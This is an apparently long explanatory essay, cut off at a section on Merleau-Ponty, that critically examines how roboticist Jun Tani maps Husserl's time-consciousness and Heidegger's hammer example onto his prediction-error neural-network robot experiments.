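# Jun Tani's use of phenomenology: Husserl, Merleau-Ponty and Heidegger in neurorobotics

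## Who is Jun Tani, and why does a roboticist turn to phenomenology?

Jun Tani is a Japanese roboticist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). He trains neural networks to predict what a robot will sense and do, lets the robot act on those predictions, and then analyses what has developed inside the network. This way of studying the mind is called synthetic neurorobotics. Since 1998 he has interpreted his results through phenomenology, the philosophical study of the structure of lived experience, which Edmund Husserl began at the start of the twentieth century. He cites Husserl's lectures on time and Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* alongside papers on training neural networks.

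According to Tani's *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a degree in mechanical engineering at Waseda University in 1981 and then worked for nine years at Chiyoda, a chemical engineering and construction company. In those years he also earned two master's degrees at the University of Michigan, and in 1989 he published a simulation of a pipeline control system and a learning algorithm for neural networks. He joined Sony in 1990 and moved in 1993 to Sony Computer Science Laboratories, where he finished his doctorate and wrote his first paper on the self. From 2001 to 2012 he led a laboratory at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute near Tokyo. He then held a chair in electrical engineering at KAIST, the South Korean technical university, and moved to OIST in 2017.

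Tani gives the fullest statement of his views in *Exploring Robotic Minds* (2016), a book from his KAIST years. He asks how minds work and draws his answer from neuroscience, robotics, phenomenology and dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a state changes over time. He argues that symbols and concepts can emerge from a repeated exchange between a "top-down subjective view", which acts on the world, and the bottom-up recognition of the results. He thinks that understanding how these two conflict makes the problems of consciousness and free will tractable.

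### The pinball argument

Seven years earlier, Tani had explained in *Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality* (Tani, 2009) why he turned to philosophy. The paper opens with the behaviour-based robots that became popular around 1990. Their designers had turned away from older artificial intelligence, in which a program reasons over explicit symbols before it acts, and instead connected sensors to motors through simple rules. They found that quite complex behaviour could emerge once the robot was in a real environment. Tani grants that such robots are interesting to watch. One seeks out lights while it dodges obstacles, and another stops in front of visitors and says hello. But after a while, he writes, we may begin to feel that they are "simply like steel balls in pinball machines", bouncing off the pins until they drop down a hole.

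Tani doubts that making robots more complex, with more skills or better conversation, would solve this. He conjectures that the problem is "a fundamental lack of phenomenological constructs", and that the missing thing might be subjectivity. By this he means the particular robot's own view of the world, which develops gradually out of its sensing and moving, and which it projects onto what it meets. In practice that is an internal model that lets the robot anticipate and interpret the outcomes of its actions. A steel ball has no such model, so it has no expectations that hitting a pin could contradict. Near the end of the paper, Tani responds to Rodney Brooks, a founder of behaviour-based robotics who had argued for "intelligence without representation". Tani argues that robots without representation have nothing to make them struggle.

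This argument has a gap. Its evidence is that watchers get bored, which is a fact about the watchers and doesn't show whether a robot has a point of view. Tani's wording ("might", "conjectures") allows for this, and the passage does identify an ingredient that an engineer can add. It is harder to say whether that ingredient should be called subjectivity. A weather-forecasting program also has a model that events can contradict, and few people would say it has a view of its own. Tani's robots differ in one respect that matters to him. They act on their predictions, so an error changes what they do next, and therefore what they sense next.

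Tani turns to phenomenology to describe what happens once a robot has an internal model. The robot acts smoothly and automatically while the world matches the model's predictions, but its next act becomes difficult when a prediction fails. In his view, a system that drifts between these conditions has no fixed boundary between its "subjective mind" and the "objective world". He holds that phenomenologists had already described this kind of shifting self in their own language. He takes his procedure from the biologist Francisco Varela, whose "neurophenomenology" sets first-person accounts of experience beside neuroscience and the mathematics of dynamical systems.

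### What phenomenology is

*Phenomenology* loosely means what an experience is like. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* defines the technical sense as the descriptive study of the dynamics, structure and contents of first-person conscious experience. Husserl sought the essential properties, which an experience must have to be the kind of experience it is. When someone sees a cup, for example, a phenomenologist asks how its hidden back belongs to the experience when only the front is in view, whereas someone studying the optics asks how light reaches the retina.

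IxDF's *Phenomenology* describes Heidegger, who had worked with Husserl, as turning Husserl's project into an analysis of human existence as "being-in-the-world", in which practical dealings with one's surroundings come first. Maurice Merleau-Ponty then emphasized the body and brought in psychology. Tani takes from Husserl the idea that the experienced present has a duration, which includes the just-past (retention) and the about-to-come (protention). He takes from Heidegger the example of the carpenter who becomes aware of himself and his hammer when the hammering goes wrong, and from Merleau-Ponty the idea that perception belongs to an active body. The importance of each philosopher varies between Tani's texts, and the 2009 paper relies on Husserl and Heidegger without citing Merleau-Ponty.

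### Prediction, error and the two phases

The correspondences Tani draws all depend on one kind of machinery, and a small robot he built in the 1990s illustrates it well. The robot has a camera on a rotating head and travels round a closed workspace by following the wall. It passes five landmarks (two coloured objects and three corners). At each landmark, one part of the system classifies the camera image. Another classifies the landmark's position from the distance the wheels have covered since the previous landmark and the direction of the camera. A neural network takes these categories and predicts those at the next landmark.

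A network that simply maps the present input to an output would do badly at this. Suppose two of the corners look the same to the robot, and a coloured object comes after one of them while another corner comes after the other. The present sensation does not settle what is next. Tani therefore uses a recurrent neural network (RNN), a network that feeds part of its own state back into itself, so that past input affects its next output. The units whose activity goes round this loop are the context units. They carry a trace of the landmarks already passed, and so two identical corners can lead to two different predictions. In symbols,

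$$(\hat{s}_{t+1},\; c_{t+1}) = f(s_t,\; c_t)$$

where $s_t$ is what the robot senses at landmark $t$, $c_t$ is the activity of the context units, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next sensation, and $f$ is the function that the network's connection weights determine. Nobody specifies what the context units should stand for; that comes out of training. The prediction error is the difference between $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and the sensation $s_{t+1}$ that then arrives, and training adjusts the weights so as to shrink it. In this experiment the network went through a new round of training after every fifteenth landmark. One can also feed the predictions back in as if they were sensations. The network then runs through the whole route while the robot stands still, which Tani calls "mental rehearsing".

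Suppose the robot now follows a stretch of wall where the network has predicted a coloured object, but comes to a corner instead. The prediction error jumps. Many systems would use this error only in the next round of training. In Tani's robot, the prediction has by then already influenced perception top-down, by preparing the visual part of the system for the predicted pattern and pointing the camera to where the landmark should appear. There the prediction meets the camera image and wheel readings, which flow bottom-up. If prediction and image disagree, the robot may register a mixture of the two, which Tani calls an illusion, or the camera may miss the landmark altogether. The RNN then makes its next prediction from this faulty result.

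Another rule sets the balance between the top-down prediction and the bottom-up camera image. As recent error grows, the prediction counts for less and the robot looks at each landmark for longer, so the camera image has more influence.

Tani ran the experiment three times, for 105 landmarks each, or about 21 circuits of the workspace. The error fell after the first round of training but never went away for good. Each run had coherent phases, in which the network's predictions matched what the robot sensed. During these, the network's activity settled into a repeating cycle of five states, one for each landmark, and the robot travelled smoothly and found the landmarks in order. In the incoherent phases, the predictions didn't match what the robot sensed. The cycle broke up into irregular activity, and the robot took a winding path and misdetected corners and objects. The two phases kept alternating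 although the workspace stayed the same.

The robot's own success caused this. As error fell, the robot looked at each landmark more briefly, so its timing had to be more exact, and repeated training on the same route made its predictions narrower. Eventually a small disturbance could make its predictions fail. Tani compares this to a sandpile that steepens until one more grain sets off an avalanche, and he suggests that the robot had reached criticality, a state between order and disorder in which small disturbances can have effects of any size. His evidence is that the intervals between large errors roughly followed a power law, with many short intervals, few long ones and no typical length. The alternation of phases is a solid finding, but three runs of 105 landmarks are very little data for the claim about criticality, and Tani himself writes that a larger set might be needed.

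Tani then interprets the experiment. He writes that nothing separates the subjective mind from the objective world in a coherent phase, but that conflict in an incoherent phase makes the separation explicit, and the robot's "self-consciousness" arises at that moment. The experiment measured prediction errors, network states and the robot's trajectories on the floor. Tani's claims about experience all depend on whether one accepts the inference from these measurements to a self.

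### The writings, from 1998 to 2026

Tani first took that step in 1998, in "An interpretation of the 'Self' from the dynamical systems perspective", published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The subtitle of a 2002 conference paper includes the phrase "from robot experiments to phenomenology". In 2004 the same journal published his essay on Husserl's account of time, and in 2008 he published a three-page piece called "Objectifying the subjective self". The 2009 paper brought together three of his robot experiments in a single argument about selves.

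After a gap of several years, Tani published his 2016 book and collaborated with the philosopher Jeffrey White. Together they wrote *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure Essential to Consciousness*, a three-part essay for the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers. The first part (White and Tani, 2016) introduced the themes, and the second reviewed the robot experiments. In the third, White and Tani (2017) start from John Searle's view that consciousness is biological and irreducible, then distinguish simulated consciousness from "formal consciousness", their term for a system that has the dynamic structure they consider essential to consciousness. In 2019 Tani wrote a symposium paper on the minimal self and the narrative self, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's distinction between the immediate subject of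 experience and the self of a life story. Tani and White published a review on the "self in the shared world" in 2020.

By then his technical vocabulary had changed. He now builds his models on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that humans and animals perceive, learn and act to minimise surprise. His ideas changed less than his vocabulary, since prediction and its errors had been central to his work from the start. Yamashita (2024), in *Intuitive explanation of FEP related to cognitive neuroscience and developmental disorders*, lists a 2003 network model of Tani's as an independent source of predictive processing, alongside the Bayesian models of Friston and others. Yamashita has published with Tani since 2008, so this is a colleague's judgement.

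Tani was still speaking publicly about consciousness in July 2024, when he gave a keynote in Tokyo for the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness on the "structural basis for autonomy of consciousness" (ASSC, 2024). None of the talks he lists for 2025 and 2026 has consciousness or phenomenology in its title.

The old hypothesis still appears in print. Oyama, Matsumoto and Tani (2025), in *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering*, simulate a network with one adjustable number that sets how closely its inferences must stick to what it has learned to predict. When recent average error falls low enough, the number tends to switch to a high value and top-down prediction takes over, which they compare to mind-wandering. When error climbs, the number tends to drop and the input takes over, as in focused attention. This is close to the rule that governed the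 wall-following robot. In their discussion they cite the 1998 paper and repeat its claim that self-consciousness arises in "moments of incoherence between internal predictions and external sensory feedback". They present it as a hypothesis, and suggest that it may need an extra level of the network that monitors the error itself. Their references no longer include Husserl, Heidegger or Merleau-Ponty.

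A year later the same mechanism ran on a humanoid robot while a person moved its arms. Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, report that the robot resisted the person less when the network switched from prediction to input. In the simplest task the excess torque fell from 6.86 to 3.57 newton-metres. They mention mind-wandering again, but add, "This correspondence is functional rather than phenomenological." They write that any extension of the model towards imagination or dreaming would remain a computational hypothesis and make no claim about phenomenal consciousness. They use "phenomenological" loosely here, so they are not rejecting Husserl. But in 1998 and again in 2009, Tani had moved from a robot's failed predictions to its being conscious of itself, and the 2026 paper does not take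 that step.

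## How does Tani find Husserl's account of time in a neural network?

People who turned on a television a few minutes ago remember it as a few separate events, not as a video recording of the whole movement. In *The Dynamical Systems Accounts for Phenomenology of Immanent Time*, Tani (2004) writes that he remembers sitting down on the couch, then picking up the remote control, then pushing the button, although these movements ran into one another at the time. His question comes from Husserl, who asked how a continuous flow of experience becomes a series of separate events that each have a place in time.

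Husserl calls that ordered series objective time, and Tani takes this to mean time as we experience it when we recall our own past, not the time of physics. Bogotá and Djebbara (2023), in *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology*, read Husserl more broadly. They find three levels in his account. Empirical objects, including those of physics, belong to objective time. A melody, as someone hears it, belongs to subjective time, and beneath both lies an "absolute" flow of consciousness. They add that a full account of objective time would probably need to include Husserl's later work on how people share a world. Tani is asking a narrower question, because his robot is alone.

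### Do Mi So

Husserl's standard example is a melody. If a listener were aware only of the note sounding at that instant, she would hear successive notes but never a tune. Husserl concluded that every moment of hearing has three parts. When a listener to the phrase "Do Mi So" reaches "Mi", she has a primal impression of "Mi", a retention of "Do" as just past, and a protention of "So" as about to come. If "So" comes, it fulfils the protention, but anything else frustrates it and surprises her.

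Husserl distinguished retention from ordinary memory. Remembering yesterday's concert is a separate act, which he called recollection. He also rejected the view of his teacher Franz Brentano that imagination supplies the notes that have gone, because this would leave no difference between hearing a melody and imagining one. *What is it like to be a bot?*, a 2024 article on GPT-4, quotes the model comparing retention to the way it stores and retrieves its training data, and remarks that many readers of Husserl also confuse retention with memory.

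The philosopher Tim van Gelder, in *Wooden Iron?* (1996), lists other features of retention that Husserl described. Retention happens now, although it is directed at the past. It presents notes as past to different degrees, so that when "So" sounds, "Do" is further back than "Mi". It fades continuously and reaches back only a limited way. Protention is similar but points forward, and it has to stay partly open because the future is not yet settled.

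Tani asks when the just-past stops being part of this extended present and becomes a past that one has to recall. He proposes that this happens where the flow of experience breaks into segments. Suppose a listener hears "Do Mi So" followed by "Re Fa La", and knows both phrases well. Within each phrase, the sounds match what she anticipates. Between the phrases the match fails, because "Do Mi So" doesn't determine what comes next.

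If she hears the two phrases together often enough, they become one larger unit, and she retains the whole of "Do Mi So" while "Re Fa La" is playing. If "Ti Re So" came in place of "Re Fa La", Tani thinks she would say that *now* she hears a strange phrase. If she heard "Re Re Fa", where the second note is a slip, she would say that *now* she hears a strange note. He concludes that "now" attaches to the level where the disruption occurs.

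Tani offers these examples as illustrations; he did not play them to his network. They also conflate how far the present extends with what a listener refers to as "now". A wrong note sounds wrong because the listener still retains the notes before it. If the disruption ended her present, the earlier notes would no longer be in it for the wrong note to clash with.

### Five networks at each of two levels

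The model that Tani uses to explain all this is one he had built with Stefano Nolfi in the late 1990s, a "mixture of RNN experts". It has two levels, with five small recurrent neural networks at each. The five at the lower level all receive the same six numbers, which describe what the robot senses and how it is moving, and each predicts the next six. Each network also has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much its prediction counts. The gates follow the formula

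$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is an adjustable internal value for network $i$. The formula makes the five gates add up to 1, so one gate can open only as others close. The prediction of the whole level is the average of the five predictions, weighted by their gates.

When the next sensation arrives, the program compares it with each prediction and calculates a posterior weight, which is the probability that network $i$ was the right one for this step:

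$$p_i = \frac{g_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-E_j/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the squared prediction error of network $i$, and $\sigma^2$ sets how steeply the weight falls as error grows. In an invented example with only two networks, both gates are 0.5, the squared errors are 0.02 and 0.06, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.01. The exponential terms are then $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, and the posterior weights are about 0.88 and 0.12.

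The program moves each gate towards its posterior weight, so the better network's gate starts to rise from 0.5 towards 0.88. It also trains each network on its own error in proportion to its weight, so the better predictor gets most of the training and becomes better still at this kind of stretch. Early on, no network has much of an advantage and the gates stay mixed, but small advantages grow into specialities that nobody assigned in advance.

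The gates take time to settle. The program stores the last 80 steps in a short-term window and keeps revising the gates for each step as it moves back through the window. A damping term prevents the gates from jumping open and shut at every step.

The five networks at the higher level work by the same rules, but their input is the state of the five lower gates, sampled once every ten steps, instead of the robot's sensations. They learn to predict which lower network will be winning next. If lower network 4 specialises in straight walls and network 3 in left turns, a higher network can learn the order of walls and turns in a particular place.

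### Two rooms and a door

Tani tried this on a simulated robot with range sensors, in a workspace of two rooms joined by a door. The robot circled one room three times, then the door opened and it went through and circled the other room three times. It continued like this for five room visits and about 2,100 steps. A built-in controller steered the robot towards open space.

On the robot's first visit to Room A, one lower network won along straight walls, and another won at both left turns and a T-junction. In Room B, a third network won at right turns. When the robot returned to Room A, a fourth network won at the T-junction, which was now distinguished from the left turns. After that, which network won in each situation hardly changed. The lower level had learned four units (straight wall, left turn, right turn, T-junction), and its fifth network had no speciality.

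The higher level could settle only after the lower level had. When the lower units changed, another higher network replaced the one that had first won in Room A. From about step 800, one higher network won whenever the robot was in Room A and a different one won whenever it was in Room B. When the robot moved from Room B to Room A at about step 1,770, the Room B network's error rose, the Room A network's error fell, and the switch took only a few of the higher level's steps.

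Tani ran the experiment five times with different starting positions and different random connection weights. In four runs the higher level distinguished the two rooms, and in three of those the lower level also had the same structure as in the run described here. In the remaining run, the lower units kept drifting and the higher level never stabilised. The results show that such units can form without anyone labelling them, but five runs are too few to establish how reliably they do.

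In one respect this is a weaker basis for phenomenology than the wall-following robot of the 1990s, whose predictions affected what it perceived. Here the networks had no influence on steering, so a wrong prediction changed the learning and the gates but not what the robot did next. Without noise, the robot followed the same path on every circuit of a room.

### Why the cuts fall where they do

While the robot follows a straight wall, its next sensation is easy to predict. At the end of the wall it sometimes turns left and sometimes right, and what it has just sensed doesn't determine which. Prediction error therefore rises between movements, where one network takes over from another. Tani infers that if a left turn always followed a straight wall, one network would learn the two as a single unit. He explains the rooms in the same way. The door opens only once in three circuits, so a higher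 network learns the repeating loop of one room but not the rare way out. He expects that if the door opened every time, one network could learn the whole journey as a single chunk, but he did not test this.

But the door opens after every third circuit, not at random, so a network able to count to three could predict when it would open. The higher networks had only two context units each and did not learn to count the circuits. The placement of the cuts therefore depends on the network's capacity as well as on the world, and Tani notes that networks too small for their task would cut a sequence into more pieces. If human experience works like this, the present has no standard length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* describes a rival proposal, in which Francisco Varela linked the present to groups of neurons that fire in step for about a second.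 Tani's version seems more plausible for music, since a practised musician may well hear as one phrase what a beginner hears as several.

### From network to experience

Tani matches the context units, which carry traces of earlier input, to Husserl's retention, and the network's prediction to protention. The present ends when the prediction stops matching the input and another network takes over. The stretch that has just finished then leaves the flow and becomes an event of a known kind, such as a left turn. When the higher level combines such events into a series that it can regenerate, the sense of objective time may appear. Tani claims only that this account holds if the human brain is organised on similar principles.

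Tani suggests that the delay in the gates may explain why we first live through the immediate past as a mere impression and can recall it as an event only later. The robot's timing fits this quite well. On the second visit to Room A, most units lasted between 7 and 13 steps, and the higher level read the gates as they stood 20 steps back in the window, so the robot had usually moved on to another unit before the higher level received the previous one. The objection about the wrong note is also weaker, because the steps before a break are still in the window when the break comes. However, Tani chose the length of the delay himself, and he slowed the gates for a practical reason, to stop them flickering.

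The mapping is weakest for objective time. Tani writes that the sense of it may appear when experience is rebuilt from reusable units and loses its "peculiarity". For Husserl, as Bogotá and Djebbara explain, a note that sinks into the past keeps its individuality and is still that very note, now heard as having occurred. In the simulation, a left turn on the first circuit and the same turn on the second activate the same lower network. The higher networks' failure to predict the door suggests that they couldn't distinguish the circuits either. They had learned that a wall comes before a turn, which is an order among *kinds* of event, but to date a left turn, one has to know which one it was. Tani's results also all concern prediction while the robot was moving, and he reports no test of recall.

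### Does a trace of the past present the past?

Before Tani, Van Gelder had looked for retention in a dynamical system. He used Lexin, a neural network by Sven Anderson and Robert Port that recognises simple sound patterns. One can picture the network's state as a point moving through a space of possible states. Each sound pushes the point in a different direction, and if the sounds form a familiar pattern, the point passes through a particular region. Its current location depends on which sounds came before and in what order. Van Gelder claims that this location *is* retention. He claims it is also protention, because the way the system moves on from there reflects the earlier sounds. He compares this to the discovery of what genes are made of, after the theory of heredity had specified what they must do.

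The proposal matches most of van Gelder's list, because the location is a present fact, it changes continuously, and old influences on it fade. He drops one item, Husserl's claim that retention is a kind of perception of the past. Husserl himself worried that a "perceived past" sounds like "wooden iron", and van Gelder thinks the worry was right.

In a 2006 article on connecting neuroscience with Husserl's account of time, the philosopher Rick Grush criticised van Gelder, Varela and the philosopher Dan Lloyd. Grush does not discuss Tani, but his objection to van Gelder applies to Tani too. The objection is that a state can be a product of the past without presenting the past. A dent in a car door depends on an earlier collision, and an expert could work out the collision's angle and speed from it, but the dent doesn't present the collision to the door as something that has just happened.

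Tani's context units do more than hold a trace of the past, as a dent does, because the network uses them to predict what comes next. But that is their only use, and training does nothing to make them keep information that doesn't help with prediction. Suppose "Do Mi So" and "Fa Mi So" were always followed by the same phrase. Once "Mi" had sounded, the network could lose the difference between them without predicting any worse. A listener who has reached "Mi" still hears it as coming after "Do" or after "Fa". She is aware of the earlier note as past, whether or not it helps her predict anything, and Tani's account doesn't explain how the context units would provide this awareness.

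Grush's alternative is a system that estimates, at each moment, a short stretch of a process, including its recent past and near future. Tani's model contains something like this, though he doesn't identify it with retention. Its short-term window holds the last 80 steps in order, and the program keeps revising which network each step belongs to. But the window stores copies of past input, and Husserl insisted that retention is not an image or an echo. Van Gelder also objected to such stores, because models that record a whole tune before analysing it imply that a listener must wait for the end to hear it as a tune. This objection applies only partly to Tani's network, which starts processing each step as it arrives. Retention in the model must still come either from context units that don't clearly present the past or from a stored record that Husserl would not have accepted.

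### Later computational readings

Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2022) attempted a similar mapping with newer mathematics in *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference*. Active inference is the branch of Friston's free energy principle that models perception and action as inference about hidden causes. They match what the senses deliver to the model's observations, and what a person perceives to the hidden states that the model infers from them. A protention is a prediction, and free energy measures how badly it failed. Husserl also thought that retentions fade and "sediment" into background knowledge, which then shapes what we expect. Tani's mapping leaves this out, but Albarracin and colleagues match it to the model's learned parameters. In Tani's network, the connection weights could play that role.

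For deliberate recollection, they suggest a higher level that summarises the levels below it in coarser units. This is close to Tani's design, although they don't cite him. They are less definite about retention itself, offering several candidates without choosing between them. They call the whole mapping a "first sketch" and say that a fuller discussion would need a comparison with Grush. They also take no position on whether such models describe real processes in the brain or are just useful tools for describing experience. Someone who wants only a useful description can set Grush's objection aside, but then the model no longer explains how the past comes to appear in the present, which is something Tani wants to explain.

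Bogotá and Djebbara address a different difficulty, the mismatch between the continuous flow of experience and the discrete steps in which computational models usually run. They argue that active inference can reconcile the two because its estimate of the present moment draws on past and future moments, and they conclude that it qualifies as a model for phenomenology. Tani's network also runs in discrete steps, and he doesn't explain how its context units would make experience continuous.

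They also hold that phenomenology has to come first, because a model's variables mean something only in relation to a careful description of experience. Incao's doctoral thesis, *Insights on the self from a cognitive robotics perspective* (2024), follows that order. It starts from Husserl's three-part present, predictive processing and the minimal self, and proposes a robot architecture that others might build. Tani started from the engineering. He and Nolfi designed their networks to divide up a robot's movements, and during that work he noticed that the problem resembled Husserl's. He therefore did not build Husserl's answer into the machine, but the design also did not have to satisfy Husserl's descriptions. The mapping is weakest for the pastness of the past and the date of an event, neither of which the robot needed to make predictions as it moved around two rooms.

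## What does Tani take from Heidegger's hammer and Merleau-Ponty's body?

In Tani's account of time, prediction errors divide experience into events. He also thinks a person becomes aware of herself when a prediction fails, and supports this with a passage about a carpenter and a hammer in Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927).

A carpenter at work attends to the shelf he is building and hardly notices the hammer. If the head comes loose, he stops and sees the hammer as an object with a weight and a defect. Heidegger argues that a hammer is a hammer only in relation to nails, boards and someone who needs a shelf, and that people usually notice these connections only when something interrupts the work.

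In *An Interpretation of the “Self” From the Dynamical Systems Perspective* (1998), Tani writes that carpenter and hammer function as a unity while the hammering goes well. When it goes wrong, the carpenter notices the hammer and himself as separate things, and so becomes self-conscious. The step to self-consciousness is Tani's own. Heidegger avoided the vocabulary of consciousness and wanted to get away from the picture of a subject facing an object. In a 2009 footnote, Tani grants that the distinction between subject and object exists only for an outside observer. If so, it is hard to see how the distinction could become explicit for the robot.

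Tani returned to the hammer in 2008, in a commentary on "How and why the brain lays the foundations for a conscious self", an article by the cognitive scientist Martin Butz in *Constructivist Foundations*. Butz had argued that a conscious self develops from a drive to anticipate, and that tools play a part in this. While someone uses a familiar tool, her brain treats it as part of her body's space, and when she puts it down she sees it as an object again. Butz suggested that this change might lead her to treat herself as an object too.

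In *Objectifying the Subjective Self*, Tani replies that anticipating the results of one's own movements might not be enough. He concludes that the self can exist in a coherent phase but is "consciously aware only in the incoherent phase". This is a stronger claim than he made ten years earlier, when he wrote that self-consciousness was much diminished in coherent phases. But he now also separates having a self from being conscious of it.

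### A robot with one camera and two uses for it

In the commentary, Tani cites as evidence the wall-following robot of the 1990s, which alternated between coherent and incoherent phases. The 1998 paper shows why it was so easy to disrupt. The robot must point its camera left, at the edge between wall and floor, to steer, and right to find coloured objects. A look along the wall takes about two seconds. Recognising an object can take several, and the robot can't steer in the meantime. If it looks at an object for too long, it may hit the wall, and if it looks too briefly, it may mistake the object for another.

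Prediction helps the robot divide its time between looking left and looking right. A Hopfield network, which turns a noisy picture into the nearest pattern it has stored, processes the image of the object. It is connected to a set of units that compete until one wins, and the winner stands for a kind of object. The RNN's prediction gives one unit an advantage at the start, so a correct prediction speeds up recognition. The program also keeps a running measure of how accurate the predictions have been. When this measure is above a threshold, the camera turns right if the RNN predicts an object. Otherwise, the camera alternates between left and right regardless of the prediction. Tani describes this measure as a kind of "awareness" of how familiar the robot is with its situation.

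Tani called each round of training "sleep". Training a network only on its latest experience tends to destroy what it learned earlier, so the RNN regenerated old sequences and trained on them together with the new sequence. Tani modelled this on the theory that the hippocampus, which stores recent episodes, passes them to the cortex during sleep.

In the first run, one such sleep came between an incoherent phase (the 60th to 74th landmarks) and a coherent one (the next 15). Tani also let the network run on its own predictions and measured how fast two nearly identical states drifted apart. This rate is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value indicates chaos. It reached 0.0011 in the first run, barely above zero, and 0.14 in the second.

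Tani reported in 1998 that the error came down completely in the third run, and he described the network's dynamics as varying from time to time only in the first two. The evidence for spontaneous switching therefore comes mainly from those two runs. His 2009 account does not mention that the third run was different.

Tani then added a sharp corner to the workspace of the third run, which brought the number of landmarks to six. The error stayed high while the robot passed about 60 landmarks, and the network needed several more rounds of training before it settled into a cycle of six. At first, the robot's average error was still low, so its old predictions overrode the camera, which disrupted the links it had already learned between images and landmarks. This failure is closer to the carpenter's case than the spontaneous ones are, because something in the world had changed.

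### Why the self comes and goes

If self-consciousness arises only in incoherent phases, it is intermittent. Tani connects this with the philosopher Galen Strawson's comparison of the self to a string of pearls, each a distinct thing that exists for a while. The Buddhist writer Jeremy Hayward had asked what holds the pearls together. Tani answers that the underlying dynamics of the whole system persist and produce both the smooth stretches and the breakdowns. He writes that a system with a self follows a path that never repeats, unlike a machine, which does exactly the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs.

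Tani's second condition is that the system must work towards stability, as the robot does when it learns to predict better, while its body and surroundings keep disrupting the result. He calls this combination an "open dynamic structure". The second condition excludes weather, which also never repeats.

In later papers, Tani adds William James's comparison of consciousness to a bird that alternates between flying and perching. Tani thinks we become aware of the self during the flights. James thought that we easily notice the perchings but can hardly catch the flights, so his comparison supports the idea that consciousness alternates, but not Tani's view of when we notice ourselves.

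### Minimal, social and self-referential selves

In 2009 Tani called the wall-following robot's intermittent self a "minimal self", after Gallagher, and added experiments on a "social" and a "self-referential" self. Both use an RNN with "parametric biases", a few extra inputs that work like a dial. With the connection weights fixed, one setting makes the network produce one movement and another setting a different one. Prediction error turns the dial. Tani and White (2020), in *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*, give a rule that amounts to

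$$pb_{n+1} = pb_n - \alpha\,\bigl(pb_n + \nabla E(pb_n)\bigr)$$

where $pb_n$ is the setting after $n$ adjustments, $E$ is the prediction error over a window of recent steps, $\nabla E$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\alpha$ is the size of each adjustment. The rule moves the setting in the direction that reduces error, while the separate $pb_n$ term pulls it back towards zero. Tani treats the setting as the robot's intention.

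In an experiment on the social self, a Sony humanoid robot learned to imitate four repeating hand movements. Five people who didn't know the movements then had an hour each to find the ones they could perform in synchrony with the robot. At first, neither side could follow the other. Synchrony then came and went, and during this stage most of the people reported that the robot occasionally seemed to have a "will" of its own. By the end, most could lead the robot whenever they wanted. Tani concludes that we perceive a self in others when we can only partly predict them. This is a plausible idea about how people attribute selves, but the reports, like the boredom in his pinball argument, are evidence about the people rather than the robot.

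The self-referential self comes from a robot arm that learned seven movements, such as approaching an object and pushing it. A higher network learned to predict how the lower network's dial would change. Tani calls this self-referential because the robot's own experience has become a set of units that the higher network can rearrange. But he thinks a genuine self of this kind also needs conflict. He trained the arm to perform one task when the object was in the centre and another when it was on the left, then moved the object midway through the first task. In the case he plots, the arm took 20 steps to begin the second task. Over five repetitions, the confused period varied from 10 steps to more than 30, with different movements each time, and once the arm knocked the object off the table.

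Tani holds that the three selves share criticality. Only the first experiment measured anything like it, a rough power law. In the third, the experimenters set the balance between top-down and bottom-up influence by hand, and the diverse behaviour appeared only within a narrow range of settings, so criticality looks less like something the robot reached by itself. The idea still remained important to Tani, and he and White later used it in their account of formal consciousness.

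The 2009 paper ends with Heidegger's idea of authentic existence, in which a person faces the certainty of her own death and reconsiders her past in light of it. Tani compares this to how his networks predict the future and revise their interpretation of the recent past. He calls the comparison "purely speculative" and grants that death means nothing to his robots. The comparison therefore keeps little of Heidegger's idea, because for Heidegger the prospect of death makes existence authentic.

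### The error at step 290

Tani (2019), in *Accounting for the Minimal Self and the Narrative Self*, returned to the argument with larger networks. One six-layer network learned to predict the next image in videos of six arm movements, each performed by five people. In the test, a person occasionally switched from one movement to another. In Tani's example, the switch comes near step 290. The prediction error rises sharply, then falls within 10 steps as the network revises its internal state until its predictions fit a window of recent images.

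Tani interprets the example as he does the hammer. While prediction succeeds, the distinction between self and other stays out of awareness. When the other person changes movement, the robot "should become aware of the gap", and consciousness should arise because finding the new intention takes considerable effort. He identifies this with the minimal self "in a pre-reflective form". However, only the visual part of the system was running in this test and the network moved no arms, so the gap was between its prediction of a person's movement and the actual movement. A sudden change on a television screen would produce the same kind of error, and nothing in the example shows why this error should involve a self.

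A companion experiment did include movement. Three people each performed nine sequences, each made up of three movements from a set of nine, while a tutor guided the arms of a simulated humanoid to match. After training on the 27 sequences, the lower layers could generate the separate movements, and a slowly changing higher layer combined them. Tani says, as he does of the two-room simulation, that such reusable units turn continuous experience into episodes. He sees this as the development of a narrative self, which can represent its own experience objectively.

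But a sequence of three arm movements doesn't identify who made them, as a life story of the kind Gallagher has in mind would. Tani and White make the more defensible claim that the ability to divide and recombine experience can provide a basis for a narrative self.

### Agency without breakdown

Gallagher also connects the minimal self with a sense of agency, the sense that I am the one producing an action. Tani and White describe this sense as a match between what an agent intends and the outcome it anticipates, which Tani can study in a machine. Ohata and Tani (2020), in *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition*, studied it in a simulation of agents that imitate each other and may have conflicting intentions.

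In *Characterizing the sense of agency in human–robot interaction*, Ohata and Tani (2025) had a robot and a person imitate each other. The robot behaved egocentrically when the top-down process had more priority in its network. This shows how the balance between prediction and input can change a robot's social behaviour, but it doesn't support Tani's reading of the hammer. If the sense of agency is a match between intention and outcome, it should be strongest when everything goes well, yet according to the 2008 commentary the self is not conscious then.

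### Merleau-Ponty's smaller part

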